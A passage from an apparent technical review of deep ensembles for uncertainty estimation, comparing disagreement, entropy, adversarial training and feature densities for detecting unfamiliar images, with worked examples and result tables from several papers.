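A large variance makes errors cheaper but raises the first term. If the squared error at some input is typically 4, the loss is lowest at σ² = 4. The ensemble's prediction is a mixture of M Gaussians, which the method replaces with one Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

μ\* = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ and σ\*² = (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*²

If two networks predict means of 1 and 3, each with a variance of 0.5, the combined mean is 2 and the combined variance is 1.5. Of this, 0.5 is the average variance of the two networks and 1 comes from the spread of their means.

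A common shortcut is to train networks that output only a mean and use the spread of their means as the uncertainty. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this worked worse than learning the variance. Their full method also did well on ten standard regression datasets when judged by likelihood, though its predictions were sometimes less accurate. On a dataset of buildings' energy use, its typical error was 2.09, compared with 1.66 for Monte Carlo dropout, but its negative log-likelihood was better (1.38 against 1.99). The researchers attribute this to the loss, which measures the quality of the variances as well as the means.

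### Splitting the entropy

For classification, the entropy of the averaged prediction p̄ also has two parts. Since p̄ is the average of the members' predictions pₘ, we can write its entropy as −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log p̄ₖ. Adding and subtracting log pₘₖ inside the sum gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) + (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

The first term is the disagreement, the average divergence of the members from their common prediction. It equals the mutual information between the predicted class and the identity of a randomly chosen member, which is the average amount we would learn about the class from knowing which member was chosen. The second term is the average entropy of the members' predictions.

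| Member predictions | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both ensembles predict (0.5, 0.5), so their total entropy is the same. In the first, two fairly confident networks predict different classes, as they might for an unfamiliar image. In the second, both networks give the two classes roughly equal probabilities, as they might for an ambiguous image. Researchers usually interpret disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and average member entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

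Disagreement cannot exceed log M. It also cannot exceed log K minus the average member entropy, because the total entropy over K classes is at most log K. With two classes and an average member entropy of 0.65, for example, disagreement can be at most about 0.04. Disagreement is therefore small whenever the average member entropy is close to log K, which matters in several experiments below.

### Why separate starts give different functions

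The loss of a neural network has many minima, and different minima can fit the training data equally well while giving different predictions elsewhere. A small model shows how the starting weights decide between them. Let the logit for the first of two classes be

u²x₁ + v²x₂

with the other logit fixed at 0. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, with (1, 1) belonging to the first class and (−1, −1) to the second. The gradient for u is then proportional to u, and the gradient for v is proportional to v by the same factor. Every training step multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes.

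One network starts at u = 0.2 and v = 0.1, and another at u = 0.1 and v = 0.2. If training stops when u² + v² = 5, their logits are 4x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 4x₂. The networks agree on every training example but disagree on some other inputs.

| Input | First network | Second network | Total entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), familiar | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.040 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.693 | 0.502 |
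| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 0.9999997 | 0.9999997 | 0.000005 | 0 |

The networks disagree at (1, −1) because this input separates two variables that always occurred together in training, and the networks weight them differently. At (0, 0) both networks are unsure, so entropy flags the input but disagreement does not. Neither measure flags (3, 3), although it is three times as large as any training input, because both networks are almost certain of the first class. Training fixed how they respond along this direction, so they extrapolate in the same way.

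Ensemble members can also agree because an unfamiliar image resembles a known class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on handwritten digits. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that don't look like any digit.

### The original tests on unseen classes

The letters came from NotMNIST, whose images have the same format as MNIST's. The networks had three hidden layers of 200 units. The ensemble's predictive entropy stayed low on digits but rose on letters as the ensemble grew. It rose much faster than the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of predictions. Dropout still made nearly certain predictions for some of the letters.

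In the combined test with digits and letters, dropout had low accuracy even among its most confident answers, because many of those answers were for letters. The ensemble was considerably more robust. Networks trained on house numbers (SVHN) and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs gave similar results, with overconfident predictions from dropout and higher entropy from the ensemble. In a larger test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier only on dogs and tested it on other categories. Its uncertainty estimates for these categories also improved as the ensemble grew.

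The results of all three tests appear as histograms, without an AUROC. Adding members of the same kind can never lower the expected entropy of their average, whether the image is familiar or not, so a rise in entropy alone does not show that an ensemble detects unfamiliar images. The evidence is that entropy rose on the letters while staying low on the digits. The tests used total entropy, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from disagreement between members.

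On the ordinary ImageNet task, with all classes known, the gains were largest for the first few members.

| Networks | Classification error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five networks achieve 88% of the reduction in error that ten do.

### Does a larger single network do the same?

Like an ensemble, a larger network has lower error than a small one, so the benefits of an ensemble might come from better predictions in general. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement contributes anything more. They used five copies of each network design, with ten designs for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, and compared familiar test images with shifted ones. The shifted images were newly collected, taken from another source with the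 same classes, or artificially corrupted.

They measured disagreement mainly by the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes. This has its own decomposition, with U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ² in place of entropy:

U(p̄) = variance + average U(pₘ)

For the members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), this gives 0.50 = 0.32 + 0.18.

As expected, the variance was higher on shifted images, but each member was also less certain about them. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference almost disappeared. It was about 1% in their main examples. A few combinations, such as one network design under the heaviest noise, showed larger differences, but without a consistent pattern. Using entropy and mutual information instead gave the same overall result.

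If disagreement has the same distribution for familiar and shifted images at each level of average member uncertainty, the ratio of the joint densities of uncertainty and disagreement for the two kinds of image depends only on average uncertainty. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, adding disagreement then cannot improve on the best detector that uses average uncertainty alone.

Abe and colleagues contrasted this with exact Bayesian inference. They fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5. The variance of its predictions between −5 and 0 was much higher than near the data, even at points with the same noise level. They therefore advise caution in treating ensemble members as samples from a Bayesian posterior, or their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

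The variance, used here to measure disagreement, equals the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score, summed over classes, is better than the average score of its members. In the two-member example, if the first class is correct, the members score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82. The ensemble scores 0.50, which is better by 0.32, the same as the variance.

Abe and colleagues then compared the gain from an ensemble with the gain from a larger network. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 (94.26% and 94.28%) and on newly collected images (86.10% and 86.26%). Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 on each image had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new images. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured from the same baseline, and both have more room to be large on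 images where the baseline did badly. To check for this effect, Abe and colleagues also compared pairs of similar ensembles and pairs of similar single networks, and found no significant difference from pairs made up of one ensemble and one single network.

A third experiment tested robustness. A single network's error on familiar images predicts its error on shifted images quite accurately. Ensembles followed the same relationship, so they did no better on shifted images than their error on familiar images predicted. The result also held for negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, and for ensembles that mixed different designs. The evidence on calibration is weaker. On ImageNet, a straight line fitted to the familiar and shifted calibration errors explained only 11% of the variation, so it gives little basis for judging whether ensembles do better than expected.

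These results are consistent with the finding that an ensemble outperforms its individual members. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve a network, and note that training a single network to perform as well is not always easy. Their shifted datasets contain the same classes as the training data, so the experiments concern covariate shift and leave open whether disagreement helps to detect new classes.

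### Unseen classes at the scale of ImageNet

Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks and used 200 ImageNet classes as familiar data and nine datasets as unfamiliar data, ranging from closely related ImageNet classes to medical images and noise. The table gives AUROCs, and the single-network figures are averages over the five networks. Energy is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits.

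| Score | Related classes | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Mean of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 0.782 | 0.896 | 0.860 |
| Ensemble, total entropy | 0.797 | 0.911 | 0.882 |
| Ensemble, average member entropy | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.881 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 0.779 | 0.820 | 0.835 |
| Single network, energy | 0.760 | 0.908 | 0.886 |
| Ensemble, average energy | 0.776 | 0.924 | 0.902 |

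Disagreement was worse on average than the entropy of one network. Xia and Bouganis explain this by the limit described earlier, since each member was uncertain about most unfamiliar images, which left little room for disagreement. That uncertainty also made the members' average entropy a good score. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a trained network had been confident about them. Disagreement was the best score there because the members made confident predictions that conflicted with one another.

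The ensemble still improved detection, and Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler reason. Each member's uncertainty score is itself a detector, and different members make mistakes on different images. Averaging the scores cancels some of these mistakes, just as averaging class probabilities improves classification. Xia and Bouganis support this with an inequality showing that the averaged detector's log loss is no higher than the average of the members' log losses. The inequality does not guarantee a better AUROC, but the AUROC did improve for both entropy and energy.

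These results extend the doubts about disagreement from shifted images to new classes. They also show that the choice of score matters as much as the number of networks. Switching one network from entropy to energy raised the mean AUROC by 0.026, slightly more than the 0.022 gained by using the total entropy of five networks. The comparison did not include a larger single network with the same accuracy as the ensemble, so it remains unclear whether ensembles are necessary for detecting new classes.

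### Measuring disagreement with a few members

An ensemble of five or ten networks is a small sample of the networks that training could have produced. Its members tend to be closer to their own average than to the average of all possible networks, so measured disagreement tends to be too low. With M members, the variance measure is too low by a fraction of exactly 1/M on average, which is 20% for five members and 10% for ten.

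Disagreement measured by mutual information can depend on the number of networks in the ensemble. In the supplement to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues report an average disagreement of 0.071 on test images for ten networks trained on CIFAR-10. Groups of five drawn from the same ten averaged 0.059, while the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions stayed at 0.048. A threshold chosen for an ensemble of one size may therefore be wrong for another.

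An alternative is the average KL divergence between all ordered pairs of members:

1 / (M(M − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

Pairwise KL divergence compares the members' predictions with each other instead of with their average. For two members, it is 1.76 when they predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and 4.50 when they predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). Mutual information rises only from 0.37 to 0.64 because it cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69) here. Pairwise divergence has no upper limit, so it can distinguish strong disagreements more clearly, but a few very small probabilities can dominate it. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the ensemble's size, from 20 for five members to 90 for ten.

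Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, propose a measure whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of members. It combines the gap between the two most probable classes with the spread of the members' probabilities for them. A small gap or a large spread makes the prediction less reliable. They also use the spread during training, through a factor for each class k:

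Γₖ = 1 − exp(−p̄ₖ / cₖsₖ)

Here sₖ is the standard deviation of the members' probabilities for class k, and cₖ is a learned constant. The factor is close to 1 if the members agree that the class is probable, and smaller if they disagree. Multiplying each member's probabilities by these factors and rescaling them to sum to 1 reduces the weight of classes the members disagree on. Gillis and colleagues report results competitive with established entropy-based measures.

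Their score ignores disagreement about less probable classes, which they consider irrelevant to whether someone should trust the answer. Its irrelevance is less obvious when detecting unfamiliar images, since ensemble members might agree on the two most probable classes but spread the remaining probability differently.

### Disagreement in larger networks

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that larger networks disagree less in many cases, although one might expect them to disagree more because extra parameters give a network more ways to fit the same data. They trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks with two hidden layers, varying the width of the layers and the number of training images. On MNIST, disagreement fell as the networks got wider, but their accuracy did not drop.

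On CIFAR-10, disagreement was also low for wide networks trained on few images, where one would expect it to be highest. Using these networks' disagreement to detect house numbers gave an AUROC below 0.5. The same was true of narrow networks trained on many images, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. Wide networks trained on many images detected the house numbers well. Repeating the experiments with Monte Carlo dropout gave broadly similar results.

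Wimmer and colleagues found the same drop with very little data in a much larger convolutional network, EfficientNet-B7.

| Share of CIFAR-10 training images | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.710 | 0.232 |
| 2% | 0.443 | 0.332 |
| 5% | 0.253 | 0.200 |
| 10% | 0.155 | 0.152 |
| 100% | 0.048 | 0.071 |

With 2% or more of the training images, disagreement falls as the data increase, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should, but it is lower at 1% than at 2%. Each member was much less certain with so few images, which again limited how much they could disagree. This may explain the drop at small sample sizes, but not why disagreement falls with network width when there are plenty of data.

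Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble in itself. Consider four networks, two predicting (0.9, 0.1) and two predicting (0.1, 0.9). As a single ensemble, they have a disagreement of 0.368. If we put one of each kind into two groups and average within each group, both groups predict (0.5, 0.5) and the disagreement between them is zero. In general,

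total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

As the groups grow, their averages converge and the disagreement between those averages shrinks to zero. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. If a wide network averages its units in a similar way, an ensemble of wide networks would measure only the disagreement between averages.

The part about explicit groups is a mathematical fact, and Kirsch confirmed it with ten groups of small regression networks, increasing the group size from 1 to 64. Kirsch also divided 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of 1 to 12. As the groups grew, their disagreement on images of house numbers shrank and the AUROC fell modestly. This test does not isolate the effect of group size on detection, because the number of groups also fell, from 24 to 2.

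For single wide networks, the explanation is still a hypothesis. Kirsch relates it to a theory of infinitely wide networks but calls the connection speculative. In that theory, disagreement between networks trained from different starting points disappears only if their random outputs before training are negligible, because each trained network generally keeps a trace of its initial output.

Disagreement can also fall without making detection worse. As the MNIST networks got wider, disagreement fell on both digits and clothing, but the AUROC for telling them apart rose slightly. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which can improve even as all of them shrink. But a fixed threshold would miss more unfamiliar images as the scores shrink, so it has to be reset for each network size.

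Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement within a wide network trained on MNIST by extracting ten smaller networks from it, learning which rows and columns of its weight matrices to keep. The training objective favoured selections that differed from one another but still classified digits correctly. The extracted networks disagreed almost as much as an ensemble of separately trained ones, but their predictive entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the wide network's softmax entropy.

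Kirsch also split pretrained ImageNet classifiers into parts by removing the layer that averages features over the image, so that each region gave its own prediction. The residual networks had up to 49 parts, and MaxViT, a vision transformer, had up to 256. For the residual networks, rejecting the images on which the regions disagreed improved accuracy on the remaining images more than rejecting those with high entropy, but calibration was worse. Temperature scaling removed much of this advantage in accuracy. All the images belonged to known classes, so the experiment tested how well disagreement detects wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs.

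## What training on adversarial examples adds to an ensemble

The 2016 ensemble recipe includes an optional adversarial training step, in which each network trains on every example and on a slightly altered copy of it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added the step to make the networks' predictions smoother around the training data.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

The altered copy comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

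x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y))

Here ℓ is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. The gradient gives the effect of each input value on the loss. FGSM keeps only its sign, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set ε to 1% of each input's range in the training data, which is 2.55 for pixels between 0 and 255. Earlier work used the same ε for all inputs, which makes little sense for a table whose columns have different units. Training then minimises the sum of the two losses:

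ℓ(θ, x, y) + ℓ(θ, x′, y)

Each member computes the altered examples from its own gradients, so the members can still train independently.

A logistic classifier with labels of +1 and −1 shows the effect of one FGSM step. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y(w · x) is the margin. If the weights are (2, −1), the input is (1, 0.5) and the label is +1, the margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. FGSM raises the loss by lowering the first input value and raising the second, each by ε = 0.1.

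| | Input | Margin | Probability of the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| Altered | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0.769 | 0.263 |

The margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. No other change of at most 0.1 per value would lower it further. Choosing the signs at random changes the margin much less, because the effects of the individual changes partly cancel. For a linear classifier with 784 equally large weights, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, FGSM changes the margin about 28 times as much as a typical random choice of signs.

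### Why smoothness might matter far from the data

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe adversarial training as a computationally efficient way to smooth the predictions. It raises the probability of the correct label in a small neighbourhood of each training example. Ideally, one would smooth the predictions along every combination of upward and downward pixel changes, but a 784-pixel digit image has 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations. FGSM picks one that should raise the loss a lot. The researchers also mention virtual adversarial training, which looks for the change that most alters the prediction. It doesn't need labels, so it can also use unlabelled images.

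This explains why predictions might improve near the training data. But a letter differs from every digit by far more than 1% of the range in many pixels. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present local smoothness as a source of robustness to unfamiliar inputs, but they do not derive the robustness from the smoothness. In simple cases, adversarial training can improve detection, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

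In the earlier example, the variable x₂ was always 0 in training, so ordinary training never changed its weight, and two networks with weights of 0.05 and −0.05 disagreed strongly at (2, 100). FGSM moves x₂ away from 0 in whichever direction raises the loss, so training on these examples shrinks the weight towards zero in both networks. Once the weights are close enough to zero, the networks agree at (2, 100), and comparing their outputs no longer reveals that the input is unfamiliar.

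In the other example from the previous section, two variables were always equal in training, and networks that weighted them differently disagreed at (1, −1). FGSM turns the familiar input (1, 1) into (1 − ε, 1 − ε), where the variables are still equal. Training on this new input therefore doesn't change the ratio of each network's weights, and the networks still disagree at (1, −1).

The step does not necessarily prevent overconfidence either. Doubling the weights of the logistic classifier raises the two margins to 3 and 2.4 and cuts the summed loss from 0.465 to 0.135, so training on this example still pushes the weights up. The step limits their growth only if some training examples are so close to the boundary that their altered copies cross it.

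Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct link between adversarial training and detection in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Adversarial training teaches a network to stay confident when familiar images change slightly. If the average worst-case loss on these images is below E, their lowest confidence under such changes averages more than exp(−E), which is about 0.77 when E is 0.263. Training gives no such guarantee for unfamiliar images, so the network's confidence on them should drop more easily.

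Their detector uses this difference by altering each test image in several small steps to lower its score, then keeping the lowest score it finds. On CIFAR-10, with a generalised form of entropy, this raised the average AUROC from 0.903 to 0.918 for an ordinary network and from 0.921 to 0.950 for a robust one. With plain softmax confidence, the robust network's average AUROC stayed at 0.916. The robust network came from a ranking of robustness to image corruption and had a different design, so comparing the two networks does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

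Heavier smoothing can harm detection. In *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee tested randomised smoothing, which combines a network's predictions for many noisy copies of an image. When they used the entropy of a CIFAR-10 network to detect unfamiliar images, this defence lowered the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.629 for CIFAR-100 images and from 0.897 to 0.426, which is below chance, for house numbers. The noise was much stronger than a 1% step, and accuracy also dropped from 95% to 86%. Another defence, which fixes well-separated centres for the classes in the penultimate layer's features, raised both AUROCs above 0.99. Robustness to adversarial examples can therefore come with better or worse detection.

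### Results with and without the step

On MNIST, adversarial training improved accuracy, negative log-likelihood and the Brier score at every ensemble size that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried. It also worked better than adding copies of the images with pixels changed in random directions, so training on more varied images does not fully explain the gain. They found similar results with a shallower fully connected network and with a convolutional one.

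On house numbers (SVHN), adversarial training helped a single network slightly, and its effect shrank as the ensemble grew. The paper suggests that adversarial training may hardly move the boundary if the classes are already well separated, but it does not establish whether this was the reason.

Averaging may also provide some of the same smoothing. In the logistic example, the altered input (0.9, 0.6), computed from the first network, lowers that network's margin by 0.3. A second network with weights (2, 1) loses only 0.1, because the change in the second input partly offsets the change in the first. An ensemble of the two is therefore less sensitive to the change than the first network alone, even without adversarial training. This could explain the result on SVHN, but not why the step kept helping on MNIST.

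Training on adversarial examples did not significantly help in regression. For single networks, the negative log-likelihood on the building-energy dataset improved from 1.61 to 1.51, well within the variation between test splits. On a protein dataset, it worsened from 2.87 to 2.91. The only large change was on a naval propulsion dataset, where it worsened from −5.65 to −4.08, meaning that the likelihood of the true value fell on average to about a fifth. For ensembles of five networks, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe the results with and without adversarial training as very similar across the datasets.

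Keeping the original target may be a poor choice in regression. If y = x³, moving x from 3 to 3.06 changes the true target from 27 to about 28.7, but the altered example still has the target 27. A network can allow for this mismatch by predicting a larger variance. That would hurt performance on the naval data, where the typical error rounds to zero and a good model can predict a very small variance. This could explain the result, but the experiment did not test it.

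The evidence on unseen classes is weaker. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the MNIST ensembles on letters, the most common entropy value rose slightly faster with ensemble size if the members had trained on adversarial examples. They interpreted this as a benefit for unfamiliar inputs but did not report AUROC. On ImageNet, limited computing power meant they tested only the effect of ensemble size. They concluded that adversarial training helps on some datasets and by some measures, but is "not strictly necessary in all cases".

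Later ensemble studies have not treated adversarial training as a fixed part of the method. In *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022) varied only the random starting weights in their deep ensembles. When the training data lay along a line in a two-dimensional space, the members' decision boundaries differed away from that line. A change that moved an input off the line could cross one member's boundary but not another's, which made the ensemble fairly robust. Changes along the line still fooled every method they tried.

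### Other methods with similar names

In more recent work, "adversarial training" usually means a stronger procedure, often called robust training. It tries to minimise the worst loss within a fixed distance of each example:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum by taking several small steps that raise the loss, returning to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per pixel value, about three times the 1% in the ensemble recipe. Robust training aims for correct labels under the worst permitted change, whereas Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted better probabilities. They used a single step and kept the clean examples in the loss.

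Tramèr and colleagues' "ensemble adversarial training" trains one network on adversarial examples generated from other, already trained models. Those models supply training data but do not take part in the final prediction. In the 2016 method, every member creates its own adversarial examples and contributes to the prediction.

### Training the uncertainty estimate itself

FGSM alters an image to make its label harder to predict. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, instead alter it to lower the ensemble's disagreement:

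x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓ U(x))

U is the disagreement, measured as mutual information. Their ensembles had five convolutional networks, each of which made ten predictions per image with Monte Carlo dropout, so U measured disagreement among 50 predictions. In training, they added a penalty to the usual cross-entropy on clean images:

5 × [(U(x′) − U(x)) / log K − ε / 0.02]²

For each batch, they drew ε, the size of the change, at random between 0 and 0.02, with pixel values usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The penalty is zero if disagreement rises in proportion to ε. With ten classes, disagreement should rise by 1.15 (half of log 10) at ε = 0.01 and by 2.30, its maximum, at ε = 0.02.

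The original smoothing step trains each network to keep predicting the correct label for an altered image. Everett and colleagues do almost the opposite, training the ensemble to become uncertain about the altered image. Their method needs no unfamiliar images for training and should surround the familiar data with a region of high disagreement. But a familiar image with a harmless change could also fall in that region. They did not include altered familiar images in their detection tests, so they did not measure how often this would cause false alarms. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier methods for unnecessarily labelling adversarial examples as out-of-distribution.

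Everett and colleagues judged detection only at false-positive rates up to 1%, because users tend to abandon systems with frequent false alarms. They measured the area under this part of the ROC curve and rescaled it so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.75 means the detector catches about half of the unfamiliar images, averaged over this range. All columns in the table use disagreement as the detection score.

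| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | FGSM | FGSM, no dropout at test time | Uncertainty training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
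| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| SVHN | Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adaptiope | 0.53 | 0.52 | – | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Gaussian noise | 0.67 | 0.77 | – | 0.91 |

FGSM made no consistent difference. It scored higher than ordinary training in five tests, lower in four and the same in one, and both averaged 0.77. Uncertainty training averaged 0.91, but it did worse than ordinary training when the networks had learned CIFAR-10 and had to detect house numbers as unfamiliar. According to the abstract, the method raises the score to at least 0.75, but it did not do so in this test or on Adaptiope, a collection of object images. Accuracy on familiar images also fell by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet, although it stayed within 2% of ordinary training on the other datasets.

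Everett and colleagues call the FGSM ensemble with dropout switched off a "deep ensemble", and its scores are close to chance in most of the tests. They suspect this is because five sets of weights represent the possible networks too crudely. However, the scores measured disagreement, while the 2016 recipe used the entropy of the averaged prediction, so this is not a fair test of that recipe. Xia and Bouganis found that disagreement can be a much worse score than entropy for the same ensemble. The comparison also lacks an ensemble with neither dropout at test time nor adversarial training, so it cannot show what FGSM contributes to a standard deep ensemble.

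### Robust training and detection

Most evidence on stronger adversarial training comes from single networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods, testing each with 21 detectors on eight unfamiliar datasets. One group was trained with PGD at different strengths, where strength is the maximum Euclidean length of the change to an image. The group's average AUROC was 0.889 at a strength of 0, 0.885 at 0.1 and 0.860 at 1. At the greatest strength, average AUROC was about 0.74, and classification accuracy fell to 56%, from 76% at a strength of 0.

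Weak robust training therefore made little difference, and strong training made detection clearly worse. Accuracy fell along with detection, so part of the loss may reflect a poorer classifier. Judged against these training strengths, a step of 1% per pixel value is milder for small images than for large ones. With pixel values from 0 to 1, its length is 0.28 for an MNIST digit but 3.9 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. A single FGSM step is not equivalent to PGD at the same length, but results on MNIST are still a poor guide to how the ensemble recipe would work on ImageNet.

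Two earlier studies, each using eight robustly trained ResNet-50 networks, differed on how much the strength of adversarial training matters. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) reported little effect from weak training and a dramatic decline in detection performance with strong training. At a strength of 1, the detection error of softmax confidence was 15.32% higher than for a normal network. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) found little effect on most detectors. The two studies used different test sets and error measures, and the first averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets and the second over four. The modest drop in AUROC that Krumpl and colleagues found at a strength of 1 is compatible with either result.

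The type of permitted change also matters. On CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (2020), a comparison of robust networks, found that training against changes limited at each pixel made detection worse, while networks trained against changes limited in total Euclidean length detected unfamiliar images about as well as normally trained ones. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) found that robust training with a per-pixel limit of 8 out of 255 severely harmed the detection of ordinary unfamiliar images. After this training, the activations of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped considerably in a two-dimensional plot of the last convolutional layer. If they also overlap in the full set of activations, a density fitted to those activations will have trouble separating the images.

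The results of Chen and colleagues also suggest that densities and softmax scores can change in different ways when a network is more robust. The AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.898 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0.916 on a robust one, while that of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.879 to 0.749. The AUROC of the distance to the nearest training features rose from 0.922 to 0.933, so not every feature-based score got worse. The two networks also differed in design, so these changes can't be firmly attributed to training. Krumpl and colleagues kept the design fixed and found that the combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. A detector chosen for an ordinary network may therefore be a poor choice after adversarial training.

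None of these comparisons tests whether robust training improves an ensemble's disagreement. They also concern unfamiliar images that nobody has altered to escape detection. Both kinds of detector have performed badly against deliberate evasion. Everett and colleagues found that ensembles with ordinary or FGSM training were often close to chance, and *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports that detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance remain vulnerable even when the classifier is adversarially trained. *HALO* (2025) concludes that making a classifier robust does not by itself make its detection of unfamiliar inputs robust.

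## Densities and ensembles on the same tests

Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with deep ensembles when they introduced it. They trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 25 runs. DDU scored each image by its feature density in one spectrally normalised network, while the ensembles had five networks without spectral normalisation. The last three columns give the AUROC for each unfamiliar dataset.

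| Score | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| One network, DDU density | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five networks, predictive entropy | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Five networks, disagreement | 96.6% | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The density and the ensemble's entropy both outperform softmax entropy on all three datasets. On house numbers, they differ by less than the reported margins of 0.002 and 0.003. The ensemble leads by 0.008 on CIFAR-100, and the density leads by 0.010 on Tiny ImageNet. Scoring the ensemble by disagreement instead of entropy brings it almost level with the density on Tiny ImageNet but loses its lead on CIFAR-100. The choice of score for an ensemble can therefore matter about as much as the choice between an ensemble and a density.

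The ensemble also made about 15% fewer classification errors, whereas fitting a density leaves the predictions unchanged. Mukhoti and colleagues trained the ensemble's members in the same way as the softmax baseline and describe no adversarial step, so the comparison concerns ensembles without adversarial training. The comparison also depends on spectral normalisation, because without it the density of the same architecture performed worse than the ensemble's entropy on both house numbers and CIFAR-100.

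### Other architectures and larger images

With ResNet-50, the result depended on the training set.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy | DDU density | Ensemble entropy | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.890 |
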